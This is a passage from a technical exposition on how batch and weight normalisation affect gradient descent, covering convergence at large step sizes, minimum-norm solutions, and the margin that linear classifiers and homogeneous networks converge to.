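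Along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the error by $1 - \eta\lambda$. Descent therefore converges from every starting point only if $\eta < 2/\lambda_{\max}$. The best step size is $2/(\lambda_{\max} + \lambda_{\min})$, which multiplies the error by at most $(\kappa - 1)/(\kappa + 1)$ per step, where $\kappa = \lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$ is the condition number of $H$.

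Batch normalisation changes the output from $x^\top w$ to

$$a\,\frac{x^\top w}{\sqrt{w^\top H w}},$$

where $a$ is the trainable scale (the $\gamma$ of the batch normalisation formula). Write $\sigma_k = \sqrt{w_k^\top H w_k}$. The loss becomes

$$L(a, w) = \tfrac12 E[y^2] - a\,\frac{w^\top H u}{\sigma} + \tfrac12 a^2,$$

and gradient descent with step sizes $\eta_a$ for the scale and $\eta$ for the weights gives

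$$a_{k+1} = a_k + \eta_a\left(\frac{w_k^\top H u}{\sigma_k} - a_k\right),$$

$$w_{k+1} = w_k + \eta\,\frac{a_k}{\sigma_k}\left(Hu - \frac{w_k^\top H u}{\sigma_k^2}\,H w_k\right).$$

This loss is not convex. At its minima, $w$ is any non-zero multiple of $u$ and $a$ has the matching size and sign. The only other stationary points are saddles with $a = 0$ and $w^\top H u = 0$.

Each step moves the scale $a$ a fraction $\eta_a$ of the way towards its best value for the current direction. The curvature of the loss in $a$ is 1 for any data, because the normalised outputs have variance 1. So the limit on $\eta_a$ is always 2, whereas the limit for plain descent depends on $\lambda_{\max}$.

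To read the weight update, let $s_k = w_k^\top H u/\sigma_k^2$, which makes $s_k w_k$ the best predictor that points along $w_k$. Its error is $e_k = u - s_k w_k$, and the update rearranges to

$$u - s_k w_{k+1} = (I - \hat\eta_k H)\,e_k, \qquad \hat\eta_k = \eta\,\frac{a_k s_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

A normalised step therefore changes this error as a plain gradient descent step of size $\hat\eta_k$ would. Near a minimum, $\hat\eta_k$ is approximately $\eta\|u\|^2/\|w_k\|^2$, the effective learning rate times a constant.

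### Convergence at any step size

Cai and colleagues proved that $(a_k, w_k)$ converges for every $\eta > 0$ and every starting point, provided that $\eta_a$ lies in $(0, 1]$. Their proof uses the scaling law from the previous section, which they found independently of Arora and colleagues. Under this law, making the starting weights $r$ times longer and the step size $r^2$ times larger gives an equivalent run with the same $a$ and predictions.

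Cai and colleagues first prove that if $\eta/\|w_0\|^2$ is below a certain threshold, the run converges and the weights stay bounded. For a larger $\eta$, if the length $\|w_k\|$, which never decreases, grew without limit, $\eta/\|w_k\|^2$ would fall below the threshold at some step. By the scaling law, the rest of the run would then be equivalent to a small-step run, whose weights stay bounded, and this contradicts the unlimited growth. So the length has a finite limit, and from this they derive that the whole run converges.

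The limit could be a saddle point. They proved only for $\eta_a = 1$ that almost every start leads to a global minimum, but they never encountered a saddle in their regression experiments.

For example, let $H$ be diagonal with entries 10 and 1, and let $u = (1, 1)$. Plain gradient descent diverges for $\eta$ above 0.2. At $\eta = 1$, each step multiplies the error in the first coordinate by $-9$.

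With normalisation, we keep $\eta = 1$, set $\eta_a = 1$, and start from $w = (0, 1)$ with $a = 1$. The first step takes $w$ to $(10, 1)$, well past the right direction, $(1, 1)$. But it also increases the squared length from 1 to 101, so later steps are much smaller and the direction turns back slowly. Once $a$ has adjusted, the loss is about 0.40 above its minimum, compared with 5 at the start.

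Convergence at any step size does not mean equally fast convergence. In this example the effective learning rate after the first step is

$$\frac{\eta}{1 + 100\eta^2},$$

which peaks at $\eta = 0.1$ and then falls in proportion to $1/\eta$. A run with $\eta = 100$ converges about 100 times more slowly than one with $\eta = 1$. Cai and colleagues proved the same pattern more generally, under mild conditions on the start: $\hat\eta_k$ is of order $\eta$ when $\eta$ is small and of order $1/\eta$ when it is large. This differs from the growth law for noisy gradients, where the learning rate eventually cancels. Here the gradient dies away, so the weights stop growing and training never recovers from the excess length.

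### The reduced matrix and speed near the minimum

Close to a minimum, the curvature of the loss in $w$ is $\|u\|^2/\|w\|^2$ times the matrix

$$H^* = H - \frac{H u u^\top H}{u^\top H u}.$$

This matrix satisfies $H^*u = 0$, because moving $w$ along $u$ only changes its length. In every other direction,

$$z^\top H^* z = \min_t\,(z - tu)^\top H (z - tu),$$

so $H^*$ gives the curvature that remains after removing whatever a change of scale could correct.

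Cai and colleagues proved that the eigenvalues of $H^*$ interlace with those of $H$. Number both sets from smallest to largest. The first eigenvalue of $H^*$ is zero, and each later one lies between two neighbouring eigenvalues of $H$:

$$\lambda_{i-1}(H) \le \lambda_i(H^*) \le \lambda_i(H), \qquad i = 2, \dots, d.$$

The non-zero eigenvalues of $H^*$ therefore lie between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $H$. The ratio $\kappa^*$ of the largest to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of $H^*$ cannot exceed $\kappa$, and it is strictly smaller for almost every $u$. Near the minimum, the best possible factor by which each step multiplies the error improves from $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$ to $(\kappa^*-1)/(\kappa^*+1)$.

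In the two-dimensional example, $Hu = (10, 1)$ and $u^\top H u = 11$, so

$$H^* = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \frac{1}{11}\begin{pmatrix} 100 & 10 \\ 10 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{10}{11}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0 and $20/11 \approx 1.82$. Plain descent has $\kappa = 10$ and at best multiplies the error by $9/11$ per step, so it needs 35 steps to reduce the error by a factor of 1,000. The normalised problem has only one non-zero eigenvalue, so $\kappa^* = 1$ and a step with $\hat\eta = 11/20$ removes the error to leading order.

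Two-dimensional examples overstate the benefit of normalisation, because $\kappa^*$ is always 1 in two dimensions. If $H$ has eigenvalues 100, 10 and 1, and $u = (1,1,1)$, the non-zero eigenvalues of $H^*$ are about 18.5 and 1.46. The condition number falls from 100 to 12.7, and the number of steps needed to reduce the error by a factor of 1,000 falls from about 346 to 44. If $u$ lies along the middle axis instead, $H^*$ keeps the eigenvalues 100 and 1, so the condition number stays at 100.

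These are best cases, and the user can't set $\hat\eta$ directly because it depends on how long the weights have become. The run with $\eta = 1$ ends with a squared weight length of about 101, which gives $\hat\eta \approx 0.02$. Its error shrinks by only 3.6% per step near the minimum, much more slowly than with well-tuned plain descent. Normalisation prevents divergence and raises the attainable speed, but convergence can still be slow if the step size is poorly chosen.

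Kohler, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018), in *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*, had already proved exponentially fast convergence on least squares, but with a step size recomputed at every iteration. Their rate is of the same order as plain gradient descent's. Cai and colleagues kept $\eta$ fixed because, they argue, a step size that adapts in this way hides the effect of normalisation. If a rule could hold $\hat\eta_k$ constant, fast convergence would follow whether or not normalisation had helped.

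### Tests beyond least squares

In regression experiments with 100 dimensions, Cai and colleagues tried weight step sizes from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{16}$. After 2,000 steps, some normalised runs had a lower loss than plain gradient descent with its best step size, and the advantage was clearer at high condition numbers. They also estimated the range of step sizes that work about equally well. Under some approximations about how the weight vector's length grows, the ratio of the largest to the smallest step size in that range increases at least in proportion to the dimension, if the eigenvalues come from a fixed distribution.

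They then trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with mini-batches of 100:

- **Scaling law.** Multiplying the initial weights by a common factor shifted the best learning rate as predicted when the weights were fairly long. With short weights the curves moved away from the prediction, because the constant added to the variance was no longer negligible.
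- **Stability.** With one learning rate for all parameters, normalised networks became unstable above some maximum, as unnormalised ones did. With a separate learning rate for the batch normalisation parameters, the weights tolerated a much wider range. This fits the theory, which limits $\eta_a$ but not $\eta$.
- **Width.** In networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, the range of good learning rates grew roughly in proportion to the width of that layer.
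- **Depth.** Normalisation barely improved the best result of a one-layer network, but it helped deeper networks more. Cai and colleagues suggest that the layers of a deep network need different learning rates, so a wide tolerance lets one value suit them all.

All these comparisons use the loss or accuracy after a single epoch, so they are evidence about early training speed, not about how well the finished networks generalise.

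The regression theory does not address generalisation either. It assumes that $H$ is positive definite, meaning that the inputs vary in every direction, so $u$ is unique and every minimum of the normalised loss gives the same predictor.

### The minimum-norm solution

With fewer examples than weights, many predictors fit. Let the rows of an $m \times d$ matrix $A$ be the training inputs, with $m < d$ and linearly independent rows, and let $y$ now be the vector of targets. The equation $Aw = y$ has infinitely many solutions. Split any vector into a part $w^\parallel$ in the span of the training inputs and a part $w^\perp$ perpendicular to all of them. Since $Aw^\perp = 0$, the training predictions depend only on $w^\parallel$. All solutions therefore share the same part in the span,

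$$w^* = A^\top (AA^\top)^{-1} y,$$

and differ only in $w^\perp$. By Pythagoras' theorem the shortest of them is $w^*$ itself, the minimum-norm solution.

The gradient of the squared loss, $A^\top(Aw - y)$, lies in the span of the inputs. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes $w^\perp$, and with a small enough step size it ends at $w^* + w_0^\perp$. Starting from zero, it reaches the minimum-norm solution. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) traces this result to work by Engl and colleagues in 1996. In the earlier example with $w_1 + w_2 = 2$, starting from $(3, 0)$ led to $(2.5, -0.5)$, which is the minimum-norm solution $(1, 1)$ plus the unchanged component $(1.5, -1.5)$.

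The component of the starting weight vector outside the span of the training examples has no effect on the predictions for those examples, but it changes the prediction for any new input that is not in the span. With 20 examples and 50 weights, on average 60% of the squared length of a random starting vector is outside the span, so a large random start leaves a lot of noise in the predictor.

### How weight normalisation shrinks the leftover component

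Wu, Dobriban and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization and Convergence for Weight Normalization*, asked whether normalisation makes the start matter less. They studied two algorithms:

- **Weight normalisation** writes $w = g\,v/\|v\|$ and takes a gradient step on both the scale $g$ and the vector $v$.
- **Reparametrised projected gradient descent** writes $w = gv$ with $\|v\| = 1$. It takes a gradient step on $v$, rescales $v$ to unit length, and takes a separate gradient step on $g$.

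Let the step size for $g$ be $c$ times the step size for $v$, and let both go to zero. If $v$ starts at unit length, the two algorithms then follow the same flow. With residual $r = y - A(gv)$,

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = c\,v^\top A^\top r, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = g\,(I - vv^\top)A^\top r .$$

The vector $A^\top r$ lies in the span of the inputs, so outside the span only the term with $vv^\top$ contributes:

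$$\frac{dv^\perp}{dt} = -g\,(v^\top A^\top r)\,v^\perp = -\frac{1}{2c}\,\frac{d(g^2)}{dt}\,v^\perp .$$

Solving this equation gives

$$v_t^\perp = v_0^\perp \exp\!\left(\frac{g_0^2 - g_t^2}{2c}\right).$$

As the scale grows, the part of $v$ outside the span shrinks exponentially. The constraint to unit length causes this, since pushing $v$ further into the span leaves less length for the rest. If the loss converges to zero and $g$ tends to $g_\infty$, the final predictor is

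$$w^* + g_\infty\,v_0^\perp \exp\!\left(\frac{g_0^2 - g_\infty^2}{2c}\right).$$

The loss reaches zero if it starts below its value at $w = 0$, or if $g_0^2 > 2c\log(1/\|v_0^\perp\|)$. Otherwise the flow might get stuck at a stationary point with $g = 0$.

Wu and colleagues use $g^* = \|w^*\|$ in place of $g_\infty$, which is a good approximation when the leftover is small. They conclude that the flow ends near the minimum-norm solution if $g_0$ is below $g^*$, and that it can end further away than plain descent if $g_0$ is above it. They take the leftover for plain descent to be $g^*v_0^\perp$, but plain descent from the same starting point, $g_0v_0$, keeps $g_0v_0^\perp$, and this difference matters when $g_0$ is small.

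Solving for $g_\infty$ exactly gives the following leftover lengths when $g^* = 3$, $c = 1$ and 60% of the squared length of $v_0$ lies outside the span:

| Starting scale $g_0$ | Leftover, plain descent | Leftover, weight normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 2.32 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 3.87 | 3.99 |

Plain gradient descent ends closer to the minimum-norm solution when the initial weights are very small, but weight normalisation ends closer over a wide middle range of initial sizes. The same calculation shows that weight normalisation is certain to end closer when $g_0 \ge \sqrt{c}$ and the component of the initial weights inside the span is shorter than $w^*$.

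The effect is stronger when the scale changes more slowly, because $c$ appears in the denominator of the exponent. With $g_0 = 2.5$, the leftover is 0.52 for $c = 1$ and about 0.0000025 for $c = 0.1$.

### Holding the scale back

We can also see why a slow scale helps by following one finite step. Suppose the rows of $A$ are orthonormal and $g$ stays fixed below $g^*$. With the step size $1/g^2$, a gradient step on $v$ leads to

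$$v^\perp + \frac{w^*}{g},$$

whose length is at least $g^*/g$. Rescaling to unit length then multiplies the outside part by at most $g/g^*$. With $g = 2$ and $g^* = 3$, 18 steps shrink it by a factor of more than 1,000. While the scale is too small, the model cannot fit the data, and the remaining error keeps pulling the direction into the span.

This suggests first holding $g$ fixed, or nearly fixed, until $v^\perp$ is small, and then letting $g$ grow to fit the data. For orthonormal rows, Wu and colleagues proved that reparametrised projected gradient descent then gets within any tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the minimum-norm direction in a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The method works from any $g_0$ between 0 and $g^*$, but the number of steps grows as $g_0$ approaches $g^*$.

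For general data the discrete-time guarantee is much weaker. If $A$ is scaled so that the largest eigenvalue of $AA^\top$ is 1, the guarantee requires $g_0$ to be less than half of $g^*$ times the smallest eigenvalue. When that eigenvalue is 0.01, the initialisation must be small, with a weight vector less than 1/200 as long as the solution.

Wu and colleagues got better results in simulations than this bound guarantees, using 20 examples, 50 weights and $g^* = 3$. With equal small steps for scale and direction, both algorithms ended near the minimum norm for $g_0$ up to about 1.5. With small steps for the scale and large steps for the direction, they did so for $g_0$ up to about 3. Wu and colleagues also varied the condition number of $AA^\top$ at $g_0 = 2.8$. With equal steps, the final norm rose with the condition number, though less than under plain gradient descent, while with a two-stage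 schedule it stayed close to the minimum throughout.

Chou, Rauhut and Ward (2023), in *Robust Implicit Regularization via Weight Normalization*, extended the argument to diagonal linear networks, in which each coefficient of the predictor is a power of a trainable weight. Gradient flow on such a network favours sparse solutions, with few non-zero coefficients, but only when the initial weights are very small. They proved that with weight normalisation, gradient flow still favours sparse solutions from much larger initial weights if the learning rate for the scale is small enough relative to that for the direction. They warn that an extremely small ratio between the two rates causes numerical instability.

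*On the Benefits of Weight Normalization for Overparameterized Matrix Sensing* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that weight normalisation can speed up the recovery of a low-rank matrix from linear measurements when the factorisation has more columns than necessary. The error of plain gradient descent from a small random start can fall no faster than $1/t$, but with a generalised form of weight normalisation it eventually falls exponentially.

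### What carries over to batch normalisation

Wu and colleagues limit their results to weight normalisation. Kohler and colleagues describe the two methods as the same reparameterisation with different norms, so that weight normalisation works on a sphere and batch normalisation on the ellipsoid where $w^\top H w$ is constant. In the overparameterised case, $H$ is singular and the ellipsoid becomes a cylinder, unbounded in every direction orthogonal to the span of the data. Batch normalisation divides by the data-weighted norm, which does not depend on $w^\perp$, so a change in $w^\parallel$ does not force $w^\perp$ to shrink.

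Cao, Zou and colleagues (2023) note in *The Implicit Bias of Batch Normalization in Linear Models* that gradient descent on a batch-normalised linear model leaves $w^\perp$ unchanged. They use the logistic loss, but the squared-loss gradient also lies in the span of the centred inputs, so the same holds for least squares. The other component, $w^\parallel$, follows the update equations of Cai and colleagues, with $H$ restricted to the span, where it is positive definite. Convergence at any weight step size and better conditioning near the minimum therefore carry over to the overparameterised case.

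The preference for short solutions does not carry over in the same way. The predictor is $aw/\sqrt{w^\top H w}$, and once it fits the data its part in the span must equal $w^*$. The whole predictor is then

$$w^* + \frac{\|w^*\|}{\|w^\parallel\|}\,w_0^\perp .$$

The gradient lies in the span and is perpendicular to $w$, so it is also perpendicular to $w^\parallel$. Under gradient flow, $\|w^\parallel\|$ therefore keeps its initial value, and the leftover has length $\|w^*\|\,\|w_0^\perp\|/\|w_0^\parallel\|$. Multiplying the initial weights by a constant does not change this ratio, so in the table's setting the leftover is 3.67 at every starting scale. Plain descent can avoid the leftover by starting near zero, but descent with batch normalisation cannot, because the normalisation divides out the starting length.

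Finite steps reduce the leftover in the predictor, because they lengthen $w^\parallel$ and leave $w^\perp$ unchanged. To see this, we can add a third coordinate to the earlier example, in which the training inputs do not vary, and start from $w = (0, 1, 1)$. With very small steps, the predictor ends at $(1, 1, 1.41)$. With $\eta = 1$, the large first step lengthens $w^\parallel$ to about 10, and the predictor ends near $(1, 1, 0.14)$. The learning rate therefore affects which solution batch-normalised regression reaches, and in this example the larger rate gives a solution much closer to the minimum-norm one.

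## Which classifier does gradient descent reach with batch normalisation?

In regression, training can fit the targets exactly and then stop, but with two classes and the logistic loss, as we saw, it never finishes. The direction of the weights can still converge, and it determines which class the model predicts.

Without normalisation, gradient descent on a linear classifier turns towards the maximum-margin direction. With batch normalisation, under conditions given below, it turns towards a direction that gives every training example the same margin. Both limits maximise a margin, but the two margins are defined using different measures of the weight vector's length.

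### Linear classifiers without normalisation

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analysed full-batch gradient descent on a linear classifier $w^\top x$. The data must be separable, meaning that some $w$ classifies every training example correctly. The loss must be smooth and decreasing, with a slope that decays exponentially, as the logistic loss does. With a small enough learning rate and any starting point, they proved that

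$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + r(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest vector with $y_i\hat w^\top x_i \ge 1$ for every $i$. The remainder $r(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The length of $w$ therefore grows as $\log t$, the remainder becomes negligible by comparison, and the direction tends to the maximum-margin direction.

The exponential tail of the loss explains the result. Once the outputs are large, example $i$ moves $w$ in the direction $y_ix_i$ by an amount roughly proportional to $e^{-y_iw^\top x_i}$. As $w$ gets longer, the examples with the smallest margin, known as support vectors, account for almost all of the update. The direction of $w$ becomes a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients, which characterises the maximum-margin classifier.

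The direction and the margin converge very slowly. Their errors shrink as $1/\log t$, while the loss falls as $1/t$, so the loss can be tiny long before the direction is close to its limit. Soudry and colleagues give this as a reason why it can help to keep training after the training error reaches zero.

A small example shows how slow this is. The points $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$ have label $+1$, and their negatives have label $-1$. Only the products $y_ix_i$ matter, and these are $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$, each appearing twice. The constraint $w^\top(1,0) \ge 1$ requires the first coordinate of $w$ to be at least 1, so the shortest solution is $\hat w = (1,0)$. Its margins are 1 and 2, so only the points $\pm(1,0)$ are support vectors.

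We can run gradient flow from $w = 0$ on the average of the exponential loss $e^{-y_iw^\top x_i}$, which has the same tail as the logistic loss and is easier to solve. The first coordinate of $w$ grows as $\log t$, and the second tends to $(\log 4)/3 \approx 0.46$. The angle between $w$ and the maximum-margin direction is about 4.2° at $t = 1{,}000$, 2.0° at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ and 1° at about $t = 6\times10^{11}$.

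### Networks without normalisation

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended this analysis to deep networks. A network $\Phi$ is homogeneous of order $K$ if multiplying all its parameters $\theta$ by $c > 0$ multiplies its output by $c^K$. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with $K$ equal to the number of layers. The normalised margin is

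$$\bar m(\theta) = \frac{\min_i\, y_i\Phi(\theta; x_i)}{\|\theta\|^K}.$$

Lyu and Li assume that at some point in training the sum of the exponential losses, $L$, falls below 1. Every single loss is then below 1 too, so the network classifies every training example correctly. From that time on, they follow a smoothed version of the margin,

$$\tilde m(\theta) = \frac{\log(1/L(\theta))}{\|\theta\|^K},$$

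which differs from $\bar m$ by at most $\log n/\|\theta\|^K$ for $n$ examples. They proved that under gradient flow $\tilde m$ never decreases, the loss tends to zero and $\|\theta\|$ tends to infinity. The smoothed and exact margins therefore converge to the same value.

The proof splits the motion of $\theta$ into a part along $\theta$, which changes its length, and a perpendicular part, which turns it. Homogeneity determines how fast the length grows for a given set of outputs. If $\theta$ only grew in length, the loss would fall just fast enough to keep $\tilde m$ from decreasing. Turning reduces the loss further without adding length, so it raises $\tilde m$.

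They obtained similar results for gradient descent with finite steps, but only for twice-differentiable networks, which excludes ReLU networks. On MNIST with a constant learning rate, the normalised margin of a convolutional network kept rising after it had fitted the data, and reached about $1.8\times10^{-4}$ after 10,000 epochs. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about $1.2\times10^{-3}$, with a loss below $10^{-800}$. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the result on rising margins to networks whose outputs scale only approximately as a power of the parameters, provided the loss becomes small enough.

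A rising margin need not reach the maximum. What Lyu and Li proved about the limit is that the direction of $\theta$ approaches that of a KKT point of the problem

$$\text{minimise } \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\Phi(\theta;x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

A KKT point (after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker) satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained minimum, which here require $\theta$ to be a non-negative combination of the gradients of the constraints that hold with equality. For a linear model the problem is convex, so every KKT point is a global optimum. For a deep network the problem is not convex, and a KKT point may resemble a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the function is not at a minimum.

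In *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) constructed a dataset on which even a two-layer, fully connected ReLU network, started at random, has a positive probability of converging to the direction of a KKT point that is not a local optimum. For fully connected linear networks of any depth, they proved that the limit is a global optimum. Whether gradient descent reaches the global maximum margin therefore depends on the architecture, and the title of Lyu and Li's paper claims more than they proved.

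### How weight normalisation changes the speed

Banburski, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Theory III*, a paper whose authors include Poggio, compared training with and without normalisation as two flows. Write $w = \rho v$ with $\|v\| = 1$, and let $S = I - vv^\top$, which removes the part of a vector that lies along $v$. Let $\dot w$ stand for the negative gradient $-\nabla_w L$. Plain gradient flow then obeys

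$$\dot\rho = v^\top\dot w, \qquad \dot v = \frac{S\dot w}{\rho},$$

and weight normalisation obeys

$$\dot\rho = v^\top\dot w, \qquad \dot v = \rho\,S\dot w .$$

Plain gradient descent and weight normalisation have the same equations for the length $\rho$ but different ones for the direction $v$. Under plain descent, the rate at which the direction turns is divided by $\rho$, because longer weights turn more slowly. Weight normalisation takes the gradient with respect to $v$, which enters the model multiplied by $\rho$, so the chain rule gives a factor of $\rho$ instead. At the same point, weight normalisation therefore turns the direction $\rho^2$ times as fast.

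Both flows stop turning when $S\dot w = 0$, that is, when the gradient lies along $v$. For a separable linear problem, the direction satisfying this condition at a given $\rho$ has the lowest loss among all vectors of length $\rho$, and it tends to the maximum-margin direction as $\rho$ grows. The two flows therefore have the same limit in the linear case. In general, flows with the same rest points can have different limits. In overparameterised regression, both flows can rest at any predictor that fits the data, and we saw that they can end at different ones.

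To estimate the speed, Banburski and colleagues considered a single data point, with $\rho \approx \log t$, and wrote $\varepsilon$ for the error in the direction. Up to constants, plain descent gives

$$\dot\varepsilon = -\frac{\varepsilon}{t\log t}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon \propto \frac{1}{\log t},$$

and weight normalisation gives

$$\dot\varepsilon = -\frac{\log t}{t}\,\varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon \propto t^{-\frac12\log t}.$$

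These rates are heuristic, and the one for weight normalisation overstates the speed of convergence when some examples are not support vectors. In the example above, $(2,1)$ keeps pulling the direction away from $(1,0)$, about $e^{-\rho}$ times as strongly as the support vector pulls it back. The pulls balance at an angle of about $e^{-\rho} \approx 2/t$, which shrinks more slowly than $t^{-\frac12\log t}$. The angle is still far smaller than with plain descent, about 0.1° instead of 4.2° at $t = 1{,}000$.

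For deep networks, Banburski and colleagues concluded that if the weights converge in direction, the limit is a maximum-margin solution, and they expected several such solutions to exist. Their argument shows that the rest points coincide but not that every rest point is a maximum, and counterexamples by Vardi and colleagues show that this is not true in general.

They then extended the analysis to batch normalisation. The extension rests on several simplifications:

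- They dropped the subtraction of the mean $\mu$.
- They dropped the trainable scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$.
- They held the inputs to the unit fixed.
- They treated division by the standard deviation $\sigma$ as equivalent to division by $\|w\|$.

On this basis they described batch normalisation in a one-layer linear network as identical to weight normalisation, with the same limit and the same rate. The last simplification is the problem, because batch normalisation divides by $\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$, which is proportional to $\|w\|$ only if the inputs vary equally in every direction. Banburski and colleagues themselves remark that batch normalisation controls the size of the activations but does not directly control the size of the weights. In a linear classifier, that difference changes the limit.

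### Batch normalisation equalises the margins

Cao and colleagues kept the covariance matrix in the model. They studied the batch-normalised linear model $f(x) = \gamma\,w^\top x/\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$ with centred inputs, no shift, and full-batch gradient descent on the logistic loss for both $w$ and $\gamma$. The margin that suits this model divides by the data-weighted norm:

$$m_i = \frac{y_i\,w^\top x_i}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}} .$$

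They measured how unequal the margins are by the margin discrepancy $D(w)$, the average of $(m_i - m_j)^2$ over all pairs of training examples. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- Some $w$ satisfies $y_iw^\top x_i = 1$ for every $i$, so a classifier with equal margins exists.
- The scale $\gamma$ starts at 1.
- The learning rate is small, and so is the part of the starting weights that lies in the span of the inputs. The thresholds depend on the data.

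After an initial phase, the loss then falls in proportion to $1/(\eta t)$, and the discrepancy satisfies

$$D(w_t) \le C\exp\!\big(-c\,\log^2(\eta t)\big)$$

for positive constants $C$ and $c$, up to a shift in the time and a constant factor inside the logarithm. So the margins become equal, and they do so quickly. With $c = 1$ and $\eta t = 1{,}000$, the exponential factor is about $2\times10^{-21}$, whereas $1/\log t$ is 0.14 at $t = 1{,}000$. The actual $c$ can be much smaller than 1. It is proportional to $1/\|w_0\|^2$, counting only the part of $w_0$ in the span, because longer weights turn more slowly. It also gets worse as the inputs become less evenly spread.

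The proof compares $w$ with the vector $w^*$ in the span of the inputs that has $y_i w^{*\top}x_i = 1$ for every $i$. The loss is steeper for examples with small margins, so they contribute more to each update than examples with large margins. Cao and colleagues showed that these unequal contributions together always move $w$ towards $w^*$, by an amount at least proportional to $D(w)$. The gradient is also perpendicular to $w$, so the length of $w$ hardly changes when the learning rate is small. A growing component along $w^*$ therefore means that $w$ is turning towards it.

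The remaining difficulty is that the gradients shrink as $\gamma$ grows and the loss falls, so they could become too small before the margins are equal. Cao and colleagues proved that $\gamma$ grows only as $\log t$, which is slow enough for the margins to become equal. Convergence is fast for the same reason as under weight normalisation: the growing $\gamma$ multiplies the gradient that turns $w$, while the length of $w$ stays almost fixed.

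In our example, equal margins require $w^\top(1,0) = w^\top(2,1)$, so $w_2 = -w_1$ and the direction is $(1,-1)$. This is 45° away from the maximum-margin direction $(1,0)$. Even if batch-normalised gradient flow starts at $w = (1,0)$, with $\gamma = 1$ and again with the exponential loss, it comes within 1° of $(1,-1)$ by about $t = 15$.

The small learning rate does more than simplify the analysis. *A Mechanism Study of Delayed Loss Spikes in Batch-Normalized Linear Models* (2026) gives conditions under which one finite step moves the direction of any scale-invariant model towards or away from a reference direction. It uses them to explain how training can become unstable after the direction has been well aligned for a long time.

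The two-point example shows one way a delay can arise. Around $(1,-1)$, the curvature of the exponential loss with respect to the direction of $w$ is $e^{-\gamma}(\gamma + \gamma^2)$, which rises until $\gamma$ is about 1.6 and then falls. A learning rate just below the stability limit at $\gamma = 1$ can therefore exceed the limit slightly later in training, before the curvature drops again.

### One principle, two norms

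The results for plain and batch-normalised descent look contradictory, but a one-line calculation reconciles them. By the definition of $\Sigma$,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n m_i^2 = \frac{w^\top\Sigma w}{w^\top\Sigma w} = 1 .$$

Batch normalisation fixes the mean squared margin at 1, so the smallest margin can't exceed 1 and equals 1 only when every margin does. Making the margins equal is therefore equivalent to maximising the smallest data-weighted margin. In both cases, the exponential tail of the loss gives more weight to the examples with the smallest margins, and the model determines which norm the margin is divided by.

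For the two-point example,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the two classifiers have these margins on $\pm(1,0)$ and $\pm(2,1)$:

| Direction of $w$ | Margins with $\lVert w\rVert$ | Margins with the data-weighted norm |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 1 and 2 | 0.63 and 1.26 |
| $(1, -1)$ | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1 and 1 |

Each classifier has a larger minimum margin than the other when the margin is measured in its own norm. If $\Sigma$ were a multiple of the identity, the two norms would agree up to a constant factor, and so would the classifiers. Banburski and colleagues equate batch normalisation with weight normalisation, which gives the right limit in that special case.

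Cao and colleagues call their first assumption very mild, because it holds almost surely for randomly drawn inputs in at least as many dimensions as there are examples. But centred inputs sum to zero, so the outputs $w^\top x_i$ do too, and they can match the labels only if the two classes are equally large. With three positive examples for every negative one, equal margins are therefore impossible, and the constraint on the mean squared margin limits the smallest margin to 0.58. Reaching that value requires a margin of 0.58 on every positive example and 1.73 on every negative one. A trainable shift, which the model leaves out, could even out this difference.

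If every example has the same margin $y_iw^\top x_i$, then $w^\top x_i$ is proportional to the label $y_i$, so a rescaled $w$ fits the labels with zero squared loss. Cao and colleagues note that ordinary linear regression on the labels could therefore produce a classifier with equal margins.

A simulation suggests that batch normalisation changes which classifier gradient descent converges to. It used 50 randomly labelled inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions. The margins became equal only with batch normalisation.

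However, random inputs are nearly orthogonal in so many dimensions, so the Euclidean maximum-margin classifier almost certainly has equal margins too. The shortest $w$ with equal margins is a combination of the vectors $y_ix_i$, and it is the maximum-margin solution if every coefficient is positive. To first order, a coefficient can turn negative only if the overlaps of one example with the other 49 add up to more than its own squared length. This sum has a standard deviation of about 0.22 times that squared length, so it would have to be more than four standard deviations from its mean. The simulation is therefore better evidence for a difference in speed than for a difference in the limit. The two-point example, where the limits are 45° apart, separates the two effects.

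### Which classifier predicts better?

The theorem concerns margins on the training set, which do not determine the predictions for every new input. As in regression, gradient descent never changes the part of $w$ outside the span of the training inputs. Without normalisation, the part inside the span grows as $\log t$, so the part outside slowly becomes negligible. With batch normalisation, under the conditions of the theorem, the length of the part inside stays within a small factor of its starting value, so the part outside keeps nearly the same share of the weight vector throughout training.

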